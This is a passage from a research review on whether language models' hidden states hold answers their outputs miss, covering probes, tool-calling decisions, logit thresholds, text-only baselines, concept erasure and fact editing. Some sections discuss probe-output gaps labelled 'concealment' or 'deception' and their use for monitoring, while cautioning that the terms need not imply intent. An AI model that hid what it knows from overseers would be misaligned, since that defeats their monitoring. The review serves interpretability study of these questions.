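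Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026) chose a direction based on its effect on abstention. Their questions come with a passage that may or may not contain the answer. They added candidate directions to a model's hidden states, measured how much each one changed the rate of abstention, and used the selected direction to classify new questions. An earlier version of the study, *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models* (2025), found that the dataset's label was wrong in 26% of the classifier's apparent mistakes, so imperfect labels can make a detector look worse than it is.

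Whether a model admits ignorance also depends on its training. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 318 million parameters from scratch on classical Chinese texts, with no later training on instructions or human feedback. Its perplexity, which is higher for text to which the model assigns lower probability, was 2.39 times as high on 92 invented historical events as on 92 real ones. Perplexity separated real from invented history in six of the eight models they tested, across three languages, but none of the models expressed more uncertainty about unfamiliar subjects.

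The classical Chinese model used phrases of doubt more often on familiar questions (8.3%) than on unfamiliar ones (3.5%). Chen and colleagues attribute this to set phrases in the training texts, such as "this foolish minister does not know", which often introduce a confident answer. Perplexity is calculated from the model's output probabilities, so the knowledge it measures is external under Gekhman and colleagues' definition. The gap is therefore between two kinds of output, the probabilities and the expressions of doubt, and can be measured without a probe.

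### Stating what a request requires

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, tested whether models can classify what a user's request requires. Each request has three labels: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world, such as by making a booking. A prediction counts as correct only if all three labels are right, so random guessing would score 12.5%. On 920 requests, probes on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored between 92.5% and 94.8%. The same models scored between 54.4% and 69.5% when given a prompt that explained the labels and included four worked examples.

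The probes were trained on 1,600 labelled examples, from which they could learn labelling conventions that the wording of a request does not settle. For example, "Find a hotel" is labelled as changing nothing, even if the user means to book one. Text-only classifiers trained on the same examples scored 83.3% to 86.0%, so most of the gap can be explained without hidden states.

The probes kept an advantage over the text classifiers on 220 requests with misleading wording, such as a question about a report titled "Current Stock" that already states the number asked for. The probes scored 58.2% to 62.3% on these requests, and the text classifiers scored 35.9% to 38.6%. The comparison leaves out the models' own classifications of these requests, so it doesn't measure the gap between probe and output.

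The size of the gap also varied between labels. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 18.5 points on the need for outside information, 8.5 on the need for processing and only 1.2 on whether the request changes anything. Choo and colleagues tested only whether models could name these requirements, and a model that labels a request wrongly might still choose the right tool for it.

### Deciding whether to call a tool

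Language models can call tools such as calculators and search engines by generating text in a set format. In *ASA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate requests that need a tool from requests that do not. The probes' AUROC was above 0.998 for three Qwen2.5 models. Yet the 1.5-billion-parameter model itself called a tool for 11.5% of the requests that needed one and 14.6% of those that did not. The largest model, listed as having 8 billion parameters, called tools more often but was hardly better at distinguishing the two kinds of request, with figures of 30.2% and 28.1%.

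The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, never called a tool, yet the probe on it scored 0.9994. Because probing works as well on this model as on those that can call tools, the probes probably detect the kind of request, which is visible in the text, rather than a decision by the model. The researchers built the dataset by filtering public collections of questions and instructions with rules, and they did not test a text-only classifier. They also counted a call only if the output contained an exact tag, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model made no calls without the system prompt that describes the format.

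Wang and colleagues then used the probe to steer the model, adding a vector to the hidden state when the probe was confident that a request needed a tool and subtracting it when the probe was confident that it didn't. The published percentages correspond to 96 requests of each kind. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, needed calls rose from 11 to 34 and unneeded calls fell from 14 to 5. Adding the vector for every request gave 35 needed calls but 48 unneeded ones, so the vector made calls more likely but the probe was needed to distinguish between the two kinds of request. Even with a nearly perfect detector, the model still missed 62 of the 96 needed calls, leaving a wide detection-correction gap.

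Whether a tool is needed should depend on the model, since a strong model can do sums that a weak one cannot. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a tool as necessary if the model fails any of ten attempts at the question without tools. The paper tests four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions. The models' decisions about whether to call a tool disagreed with this measure on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions.

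Not all these mismatches are harmful. Qwen3 8B had a mismatch rate of 41.7% on arithmetic, but 38.2 percentage points of that came from calling a calculator when it didn't need one. Llama 3.2 3B's more common error was failing to call the calculator when it needed to, which happened on 39.0% of problems.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that most errors arise between "cognition" and action, because their probe is usually right even when the model acts wrongly. The design favours that conclusion, because they trained the probe to predict whether a tool was actually necessary and then treated its output as the model's belief. The more accurate the probe is, the more errors this method places between cognition and action, whether or not the model uses the information the probe detects.

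They also used the probe to decide whether to call the tool, forcing or blocking the token that opens a tool call. On unseen arithmetic problems, this cut Qwen3 8B's mismatches from 41.6% to 9.4%. Never calling the calculator would have cut them to about 14.5%, because the model could reliably solve most of the problems on its own. The probe's advantage over never calling the calculator was much larger for Llama 3.1 8B. Using the probe cut mismatches from 37.8% to 14.8%, whereas never calling the calculator would have raised them to about 41%. They do not report whether the final answers improved.

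In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) also labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed without one. Their probes reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 on six models, well below the near-perfect scores in Wang and colleagues' study, where the labels did not depend on what each model could do.

### What the size of the gap depends on

The table gives both sides of each comparison in the same unit where the published figures allow it. For the tool-calling studies, the model's calls are scored as a yes-or-no classifier, and the item counts are calculated from the reported percentages.

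| Task | Model | Items | Probe | Model's output | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal questions | Nine models, 0.5–72B | 160 (probe), 80 (output) | 96.9–100% | 35.0–52.5% | Accuracy, on different labels |
| Recognising unanswerable questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 3,369 | 97.4% | 48.5% | Balanced accuracy |
| Naming required capabilities | Four models, 7–9B | 920 | 92.5–94.8% | 54.4–69.5% | Accuracy on all three labels |
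| Calling a tool in a fixed format | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 192 (output) | 1.00 | 0.48 | AUROC |
| Calling a calculator | Qwen3 8B | 1,200 | 90.6% | 58.4% | Accuracy |
| Calling a calculator | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,200 | 85.3% | 62.2% | Accuracy |
| Calling a search engine | Qwen3 8B | 246 | 80.1% | 69.5% | Accuracy |
| Calling a search engine | Llama 3.1 8B | 164 | 84.1% | 71.3% | Accuracy |

The gaps tend to be widest where the label can be guessed from the wording of the question. A long sum looks harder than a short one, so a probe can predict the need for a calculator partly from the length of the problem. The difficulty of a factual question is harder to judge from its wording, and the gap is smaller, at 11 to 13 points. Cheng and colleagues offer the same explanation for why their probes worked better on arithmetic.

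Answer format can matter as much as the task. Ding and Zhang asked about the same contradictory stories in several ways. Qwen2.5 7B was right 26% of the time when asked whether one thing caused another, and 99% of the time when choosing between two arrows labelled A and B. Qwen2.5 72B scored 69% and 100%. Option A was always correct, so a preference for A would have raised the second score. Such a preference is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because Qwen2.5 7B chose A less than 40% of the time when the options were "Yes" and "No" written out as sentences.

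When the question asked about a "real" cause, the 72-billion-parameter model's score fell to 24%. Some of the answers marked wrong may not be ordinary errors, since smoking does not really prevent lung cancer.

Asking a model whether it needs a tool is less reliable than using a probe. When Cheng and colleagues asked whether a tool was necessary, Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" to every factual question. On arithmetic, the four models' answers correlated with actual need at only 0.07 to 0.23, while probes exceeded 0.4 at many layers and positions. Asking the question also changed the models' decisions about whether to call a calculator on 18% to 49% of problems.

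The gap shows little sign of closing as models get larger, at least within the range tested. On the causal questions, it was 62 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 50 for the largest, with no steady decline in between. Cheng and colleagues repeated their probing on Llama 3.1 70B and could still decode whether a tool was needed, but they did not report how often that model's tool calls were mismatched.

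Reasoning before answering may matter more, though most of these studies left it out. Choo and colleagues switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode, and Ding and Zhang took the main answers from first-token probabilities. In a further test on the "real cause" wording, worked examples with written reasoning raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 11% to 79%. But the right answer was always Yes, and Ding and Zhang attribute the gain to a general rule the examples supplied.

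All these tasks are short, so the numbers may not apply to agents that work through long documents or many steps. The vision-language result from Fedzechkina and colleagues is not directly comparable, because most of the loss they measured was harmless.

There is even less evidence for frontier models, because only their developers can probe the closed ones. Shi and colleagues used a related method, the Jacobian Lens, to compare hidden states from different layers. They say it can reveal intermediate concepts that a model does not state but that influence its later output. But a model can leave such a concept unstated and still answer correctly, so finding these concepts does not measure how often a model gives a wrong answer while its hidden states contain the right one.

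## Control experiments: how much of the gap needs access to the inside

A probe can be more accurate than a model's answers even when the information it uses is available outside the model's hidden states. That information may also be in the wording of the question, the scores the model gives to its possible answers, or the hidden states of a different model that reads the same text. Few studies that report wide gaps check all three. These checks also matter in practice because many developers of closed models let users see some output scores but not the hidden states.

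### A model that answers YES to everything

Villuri and colleagues built a test that compares hidden states directly with output scores. They gave Qwen3 0.6B a numbered list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and told it to answer YES or NO according to whether the conclusion follows. The test has 600 arguments, made by applying 30 proof patterns, each 8 to 16 steps long, to 20 subject areas. Each argument appears once with its true conclusion and once with a foil, a similar sentence that does not follow. The model answered YES to all 1,200 items, regardless of the order of the options. Its accuracy was therefore 50%, but a linear probe on its hidden states separated true conclusions from foils with an AUROC of 0.964.

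Villuri and colleagues trained the probe on 29 of the 30 proof patterns and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each pattern. A pattern leads to the same form of conclusion in every subject area, so a probe trained on that pattern might have memorised the form. They also chose the layer using only the training patterns, to avoid picking one that happened to do best on the test items. The AUROC was at least 0.90 for every held-out pattern.

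Each foil changes the meaning of the true conclusion in one respect. Of the 600 foils, 527 reverse it, for example by adding "not", and the others swap two names or two parts of the sentence. A language model wrote these foils and could have left traces of its style, so the researchers made 503 more using fixed rules, such as changing "some" to "all". The probed model answered YES to those as well, and the probe's AUROC on the enlarged set was 0.968. On 73 foils that use almost exactly the same words as the true conclusion, it was 0.897.

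Two text-only baselines did much worse. Counting the words that the conclusion shares with the premises gave 0.759, and a general-purpose text encoder gave 0.642. A stricter test is to delete the premises and probe the model's hidden states on the conclusion alone. That probe still scored 0.817, because a negated sentence often sounds implausible by itself. Much of the headline score therefore has nothing to do with logic. The best evidence that the hidden states reflect the premises comes from foils that swap who does what to whom. On these, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

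### Miscalibration, misalignment and absence

The model's logit margin, the score for YES minus the score for NO, ranked true conclusions above foils with an AUROC of 0.887, without a probe or any training. Its gain over chance (0.5) was 83% of the probe's. Most of the information had therefore reached the output scores, and the model lost it only when it converted the margin into a YES or NO answer.

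Villuri and colleagues describe three ways a model can lose an answer, all of which look the same to a user. To see how they differ, suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and that true conclusions produce (1, 3) while foils produce (−1, 3). A probe that reads only the first number separates the two perfectly. But the model answers YES whenever its margin, a weighted sum of both numbers, is above zero.

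| Failure | States for true conclusions and foils | Weights in the margin | Margins | What could fix the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | (1, 3) and (−1, 3) | (0.1, 1) | 3.1 and 2.9 | A threshold of 3 instead of 0 |
| Misalignment | (1, 3) and (−1, 3) | (0, 1) | 3 and 3 | Access to the hidden state |
| Absence | (0, 3) and (0, 3) | (0.1, 1) | 3 and 3 | Further computation |

The model answers YES to everything in all three cases. Under miscalibration, the margins are in the right order but on the same side of the threshold, so moving the threshold corrects the answers. Under misalignment, which Villuri and colleagues also call concealment, the margins are equal, so no threshold can separate the inputs, but the probe still can because their hidden states differ. Under absence, the hidden states are the same, so the probe fails too.

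Real models usually show a mixture of misalignment and miscalibration. The difference in AUROC between the probe and the margin indicates the amount of misalignment, and the accuracy gained by moving the threshold indicates the amount of miscalibration. A finding that the model lacks the information rules out only forms of it that a linear probe can read.

Even misalignment does not always require access to hidden states, because a model scores every token in its vocabulary, not only YES and NO. Fedzechkina and colleagues simulated a commercial service that reveals only the 20 highest scores for each query. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a classifier using those scores recovered an object's colour with up to 0.48 accuracy, compared with 0.14 from the YES and NO scores alone.

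### Repairing the answers with one number

In Qwen3 0.6B, the margins averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and none was negative. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on 29 proof patterns and applied it to the 30th, again repeating this for every pattern. With a threshold of about 2.9, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and requires no labelled examples, only the knowledge that half the conclusions are true. Because the median divides the items evenly, 81% accuracy means this threshold corrected about 486 wrong answers and made about 114 right ones wrong.

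The best threshold depends on the prompt. A threshold fitted to one wording of the question gave 77% to 83% accuracy on other wordings with a similar offset, but only 63% to 75% when the offsets differed by two standard deviations. Estimating the threshold from prompts filled with placeholder text gave 55.9% accuracy. Across 90 combinations of model, wording, answer words and option order, using five models, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93) and was near chance once the offset exceeded about two standard deviations.

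A similar repair worked in *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026), where a model had to reject a menu of answers if none of them was right. On arithmetic menus, a threshold chosen on separate examples raised correct rejections from 7% to 79%, while accuracy on menus that contained the right answer fell from 99% to 97%. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that the direction of the bias varies by model, with some leaning strongly towards yes and others towards no.

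Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect as moving the threshold. The average margin of Qwen3 0.6B fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The margin's AUROC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples did little to improve the model's ability to tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. But they reordered the items somewhat, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between the old and new margins. Letting the model write out its reasoning first raised accuracy to 90.2%, well above what any single threshold achieved on the original margins, so the extra text probably lets the model do computation that it does not complete when it has to answer at once.

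The offset can appear without training on human preferences, which is a plausible cause because it rewards agreeable answers. The base version of Qwen3 0.6B, which had not had this training, had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations, though the base version of the 4-billion-parameter model had almost none.

### Larger models

The offset disappears in the larger Qwen3 models, and the output scores come close to the probe:

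| Measurement on the logic task | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free replies | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when restricted to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| The same, with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

Villuri and colleagues list the 8-billion-parameter model among the successes of their threshold fix, with accuracy rising from 84.8% to 94.2%. But their figures suggest that the gain came from reading the model's scores for YES and NO directly, and that the threshold added nothing. The model already reached 94.3% without a fitted threshold when it had to choose between the two words. Its free replies scored lower mainly because 113 of the 1,200 contained neither word.

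Arbitrary answer labels caused another failure. When "B" stood for a supported conclusion and "A" for an unsupported one, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means the model distinguished the two kinds of conclusion almost perfectly but swapped the labels. Reversing every answer would fix this, but moving the threshold cannot.

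### A task without plausible or implausible answers

Because some logic foils sound wrong on their own, Villuri and colleagues also wrote a maze task. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and follows a list of moves, and the model judges a statement about where it ends up. Each foil gives the correct end point for another item with the same number of moves, so the statement alone doesn't reveal whether it is true. A probe given only the statement scored 0.500, which is chance level.

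Qwen3 0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUROC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, so there was little signal for either to detect. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704, a difference of 0.118, compared with 0.076 on the logic task. So even in the same model, output scores contain nearly everything the probe can find on the logic task but not on the maze task. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the maze results looked more like miscalibration, because the margin reached 0.799 and a fitted threshold raised accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

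### Confabulation, "deception" and heterogeneity

An earlier study had already questioned whether a disagreement between probe and output means that a model is lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared linear probes on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two models that are now very old, with the probabilities the models gave to their answers. They sorted the disagreements by how confident each side was:

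- In confabulation, the model gives a high probability to a wrong answer and the probe is unsure.
- In "deception", the model is confident and wrong while the probe is confident and right. Liu and colleagues kept the word from earlier papers and did not mean that the models intended to deceive.
- In heterogeneity, the probe and the output are reliable on different sets of questions.

Confident contradictions were rare on BoolQ, a set of general yes-or-no questions, and on SciQ, a set of science questions. They were common only on CREAK, a set of true and false claims, where the probes also made many confident errors. On CREAK, GPT-J's accuracy was 50.4% and the probe's was 71.0%. A misplaced threshold would produce a score as close to guessing as GPT-J's, so some of the apparent deception may have been miscalibration. The researchers used one prompt for each dataset and expected better prompts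 to change the results, especially for CREAK.

On SciQ, a weighted average of the probe's and GPT-J's probabilities was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 88.6% for the probe alone and 84.1% for the model alone, so each had information the other lacked. Liu and colleagues also trained GPT2-XL itself on questions with correct answers. The trained model's output did better than the original model's probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but 1.7 points worse on BoolQ. Part of a probe's advantage over an untrained model's output can therefore come from the probe's labelled training examples.

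### Random labels and text-only baselines

The oldest of these controls uses random labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. As a control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it.

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network's score on the real task was therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo, which is one reason researchers usually prefer linear probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control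 tasks do not resemble natural language, since a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb but must keep a single random label.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to a new problem. It uses probes to predict which hidden states from a written chain of reasoning will help a model answer correctly when copied into another run. States from early in the chain help more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

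Testing whether a probe relies on clues in the wording requires a classifier trained on the text with the real labels. Random labels can't test this because they break the connection between the wording and the label. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states predicted whether an answer would be correct at most 3 percentage points better than the best baseline built from the prompt, a difference within the noise. They beat the baseline by 7.4 points at predicting whether a model would refuse to answer or make something up. The paper's explanation is that refusing is the model's own decision, so its hidden states must reflect it. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and a model need not represent that.

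A weak text baseline can make hidden states look more useful than they are. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests. The probe's AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. Length is a crude measure of difficulty, and a classifier that reads the whole prompt might close much of that gap. The misleadingly worded requests that Choo and colleagues wrote were a harder test, and the probes still clearly outperformed several text classifiers on them.

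Free-form answers need a further control because errors may be visible in the text. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions instead of judging them and had two frontier models grade the results. For the 4-billion-parameter model under strict grading, a classifier using ten visible features, such as length and format, reached an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe on the hidden states. The model often failed by writing a fragment or half a conclusion, which can be seen without a probe.

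Careless grading can also create an apparent signal. When the researchers graded answers by matching keywords, 15.7% counted as correct, but only 5.5% did under strict grading by the two models. Keyword-matching grades depend on features such as length, so a probe can predict them without detecting whether the conclusion is right.

### Whether the knowledge is the model's own

A probe may work because its model has processed a question well, in which case another model's hidden states might work just as well. *Masked by Consensus* tests this on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It trains probes to predict whether a particular model will answer a question correctly, using hidden states from the end of the question. One probe uses that model's own hidden states, and others use those of different models reading the same question.

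On the full test sets, a model's own states gave no consistent advantage. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, so signs that one model would succeed were a good guide to whether another would. To remove this shortcut, the researchers scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other was wrong.

On those questions, a model's own states did better in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but they had no advantage on maths problems. This makes sense if the difficulty of a maths problem depends mostly on the problem, whereas recalling a fact depends on what a particular model has stored.

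The advantage of about 5% often cited for factual questions is a share of the distance between the other probe's AUROC and a perfect score. When a 32-billion-parameter model was added as a possible source of hidden states, the advantage for the three smaller models was 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC, averaged over layers. The scores were close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. For Gemma 2 9B on trivia questions, the published figures imply an AUROC of about 0.53 using its own states and 0.50 using the best alternative.

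The design also enlarges this advantage. When exactly one of two models is right, any sign that the other model will succeed pushes a probe on that model's states toward the wrong prediction, which lowers its score. The result is still evidence that hidden states contain something specific to each model, since otherwise the two probes should do equally well. But it does not show that a monitoring system would gain 5% by reading a model's own states.

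Whether a logical conclusion follows depends only on the text, so it is even less private to a model. On the same logic items, Villuri and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.990 from the hidden states of Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, compared with 0.964 from Qwen3 0.6B. They say they trained the probe on Qwen3 and applied it to Phi-3.5, but a hidden state has 1,024 numbers in Qwen3 and 3,072 in Phi-3.5, so one set of probe weights cannot fit both. More likely, they trained a separate probe on Phi-3.5's hidden states. Either way, the right verdict can be detected in both models, so detecting it in one does not reveal knowledge that only that model has.

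Experiments on models' descriptions of themselves give conflicting evidence about privileged access. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted itself. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models' explanations of their own answers were more useful for predicting their behaviour than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. Both studies measure outputs, so they don't show what a probe could find.

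### The gap that remains

On the logic task, the probe's lead over the margin shrank from 0.076 AUROC at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.010 at 4 billion and 0.008 at 8 billion. The confidence intervals for the two larger models barely exclude zero. Small differences can still matter when both scores are close to 1. At 4 billion parameters, the probe put about half as many pairs in the wrong order as the margin did (1.1% versus 2.1%).

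The same probe was right on 52 of the 82 items that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong. Its overall accuracy was 95.0%, against 93.2% for the model. These figures imply that replacing the model's answers with the probe's would also have made 30 right answers wrong, for a net gain of 22 out of 1,200. The comparison gives the probe an advantage, because the probe was trained on labelled examples and the margin was not.

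Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, removed that imbalance. They trained a classifier on everything they could obtain without hidden states: the prompt, the answer, the token scores, the model's stated confidence and its consistency over repeated samples. They then measured how much adding hidden states improved the classifier. They used two cybersecurity tasks: recalling catalogue numbers for attack techniques and software weaknesses, and answering multiple-choice questions.

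On catalogue numbers, hidden states raised the AUROC for detecting errors by 0.002 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.004 for Llama 3.1 8B. There was little room for improvement, since a baseline using only the numbers in the answer already reached 0.98 for Qwen. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when Li and colleagues added the full text of its response to the baseline, so the size of the gap depends partly on what the baseline includes.

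*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) also found that controlling for output confidence removed only part of the signal that probes read from hidden states, an average of 60.3% across 14 models. Output scores could not recover the remaining signal, whose size depended on the model's architecture and training.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. Once the baseline included features of the question, adding hidden states improved predictions of whether an answer would be correct by only about 0.05 AUROC, and the true gain could be zero. Given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, a probe on the hidden states scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline. Differences in question difficulty cannot explain that result,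 although the sample is small.

Much larger gains deserve suspicion until the baseline is clear. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) reported that using a difference-of-means direction to answer factual multiple-choice questions was up to 32 percentage points more accurate than using output probabilities. Their baseline was the average log-probability of each answer's words, which also depends on how natural the wording is. They did not ask the models to choose between the options or to judge whether an answer was correct. They have since retitled the paper *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so the original figure should not be relied on.

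A probe can also beat output scores because the scores measure something other than what the probe is trained to detect. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) replaced one step in a chain of arithmetic with a wrong result. Probes on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters detected the change with an AUROC above 0.98, while general measures of output uncertainty reached at most 0.70. A model can continue confidently from a wrong number, so these measures are a poor substitute for asking the model whether the earlier step was right and reading the YES-NO margin. The probes also performed close to chance at predicting which of the altered chains would end in a wrong answer.

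## Removal and editing experiments: whether the model uses what a probe finds

Even a probe that beats every text-only and output-based baseline may detect information that the model does not use. Concept erasure tests for this by removing the probe's direction from the hidden states before the model finishes its computation.

For a probe with weights *w*, the removal is a projection:

*h*′ = *h* − [(*w* · *h*) / (*w* · *w*)] *w*

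If *h* = (2, 1) and *w* = (1, 1), then *w* · *h* is 3, *w* · *w* is 2, and *h*′ is (0.5, −0.5). The probe's score *w* · *h*′ is now 0 for every input, so this probe can no longer tell inputs apart. A new probe might still succeed with a different direction, so researchers can train another probe on what remains, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always choosing the most common label.

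At the last layer, the effect of removing a probe's direction *w* on a YES/NO answer is easy to calculate. The logit margin changes from *m* = *u* · *h* to *m* − (*w* · *h*)(*u* · *w*) / (*w* · *w*), so it stays the same if *w* is at right angles to *u*. At earlier layers, researchers have to run the model to find the effect, because later layers transform whatever remains.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, an early language model, relies on grammar to predict words. They removed six properties from its final hidden states: each word's dependency label (its grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence), its part of speech at a fine and a coarse level of detail, whether it belongs to a name, and whether it starts or ends a phrase. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT could see the word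 it had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
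| Phrase starts | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Phrase ends | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes detected phrase boundaries well above the 59% expected from always choosing the more common label, yet removing the boundary information did no harm. Elazar and colleagues concluded that a probe's accuracy does not predict how much the model depends on a property. They report a rank correlation of 8.5, which is impossible, but their figures give about −0.09. With only six properties, a correlation would have to reach almost 0.9 to be statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. The damage also increased with the number of directions removed, without exception, which makes it hard to compare one property with another.

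The phrase-boundary result applies only to the last layer. In a second experiment, removing phrase boundaries from the middle layers somewhat lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden words from their context. BERT may use these boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last one.

The best evidence that BERT uses parts of speech comes from the kind of errors it made after that information was removed. In the hidden-word experiment, its accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In one sentence, it predicted "rotate" in place of "and". For 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after it. General damage to the hidden states would be less likely to cause such specific errors.

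### More precise removal

Removing hundreds of directions destroys much more than the intended property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three properties and compared the original method with two that alter the representations less. For each label, mean projection removes one direction, the difference between the mean representation of that label and the mean of all the others. LEACE uses a formula that provably removes everything a linear classifier could use to predict the property. Each cell below gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy after targeted removal, then after random removal.

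| Method | Dependency labels | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probing | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With the original method, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three properties. This is expected for dependency labels, because the control removed 779 random directions from hidden states of 768 numbers, which leaves nothing. With the gentler methods, random removal caused a drop of less than half a point, while targeted removal caused drops of 4 to 29 points. BERT seems to use all three properties, but the drop for dependency labels is only 7 points with LEACE and 15 with mean projection, compared with 87 with the original method.

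Even a precise method can't separate a property from other information that depends on it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) proves that its method can remove a concept completely and keep everything else, but only if the concept is statistically independent of the rest. In biographies where gender correlates with profession, removing all information about gender also removes some about profession. A drop in accuracy after erasure may therefore mean that the model used the property or something correlated with it. Either could explain the result in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026), where erasing a direction linked to "overthinking" lowered accuracy by 3.6 points and random erasures didn't lower it.

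Elazar and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by giving the true labels back to BERT and retraining its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for four of the six properties and almost fully for fine-grained parts of speech (92.7%, compared with 94.1% before the removal). For dependency labels it reached only 74%, so the removal must have destroyed other information too.

A model may still use a property even when removing it doesn't hurt performance, because linear removal methods can miss a nonlinear copy. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state have the same sign for true statements and opposite signs for false ones. No linear probe can separate the true statements from the false ones, but a later layer could. Later layers can also rebuild the removed information. After Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech information from any one of BERT's first seven layers,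 new probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy.

### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

If a model uses information at a particular place, it seems natural to change the model there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on facts stored in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

They located facts by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researchers then run the noisy prompt again, but restore the original output of a few neighbouring feed-forward blocks at one token. For example, if the probability rises to 0.5, restoring those blocks has recovered (0.5 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or 54%, of the probability lost to the noise.

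They edited facts with a method called ROME, which treats a weight matrix *W* in a feed-forward block as a lookup table. The matrix takes a list of numbers *k* representing the subject and returns a list *v* = *Wk* representing the information the model stores about it. ROME makes a small change to *W* so that the same *k* produces a new *v*, which leads the model to give a different answer. The success score is the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise.

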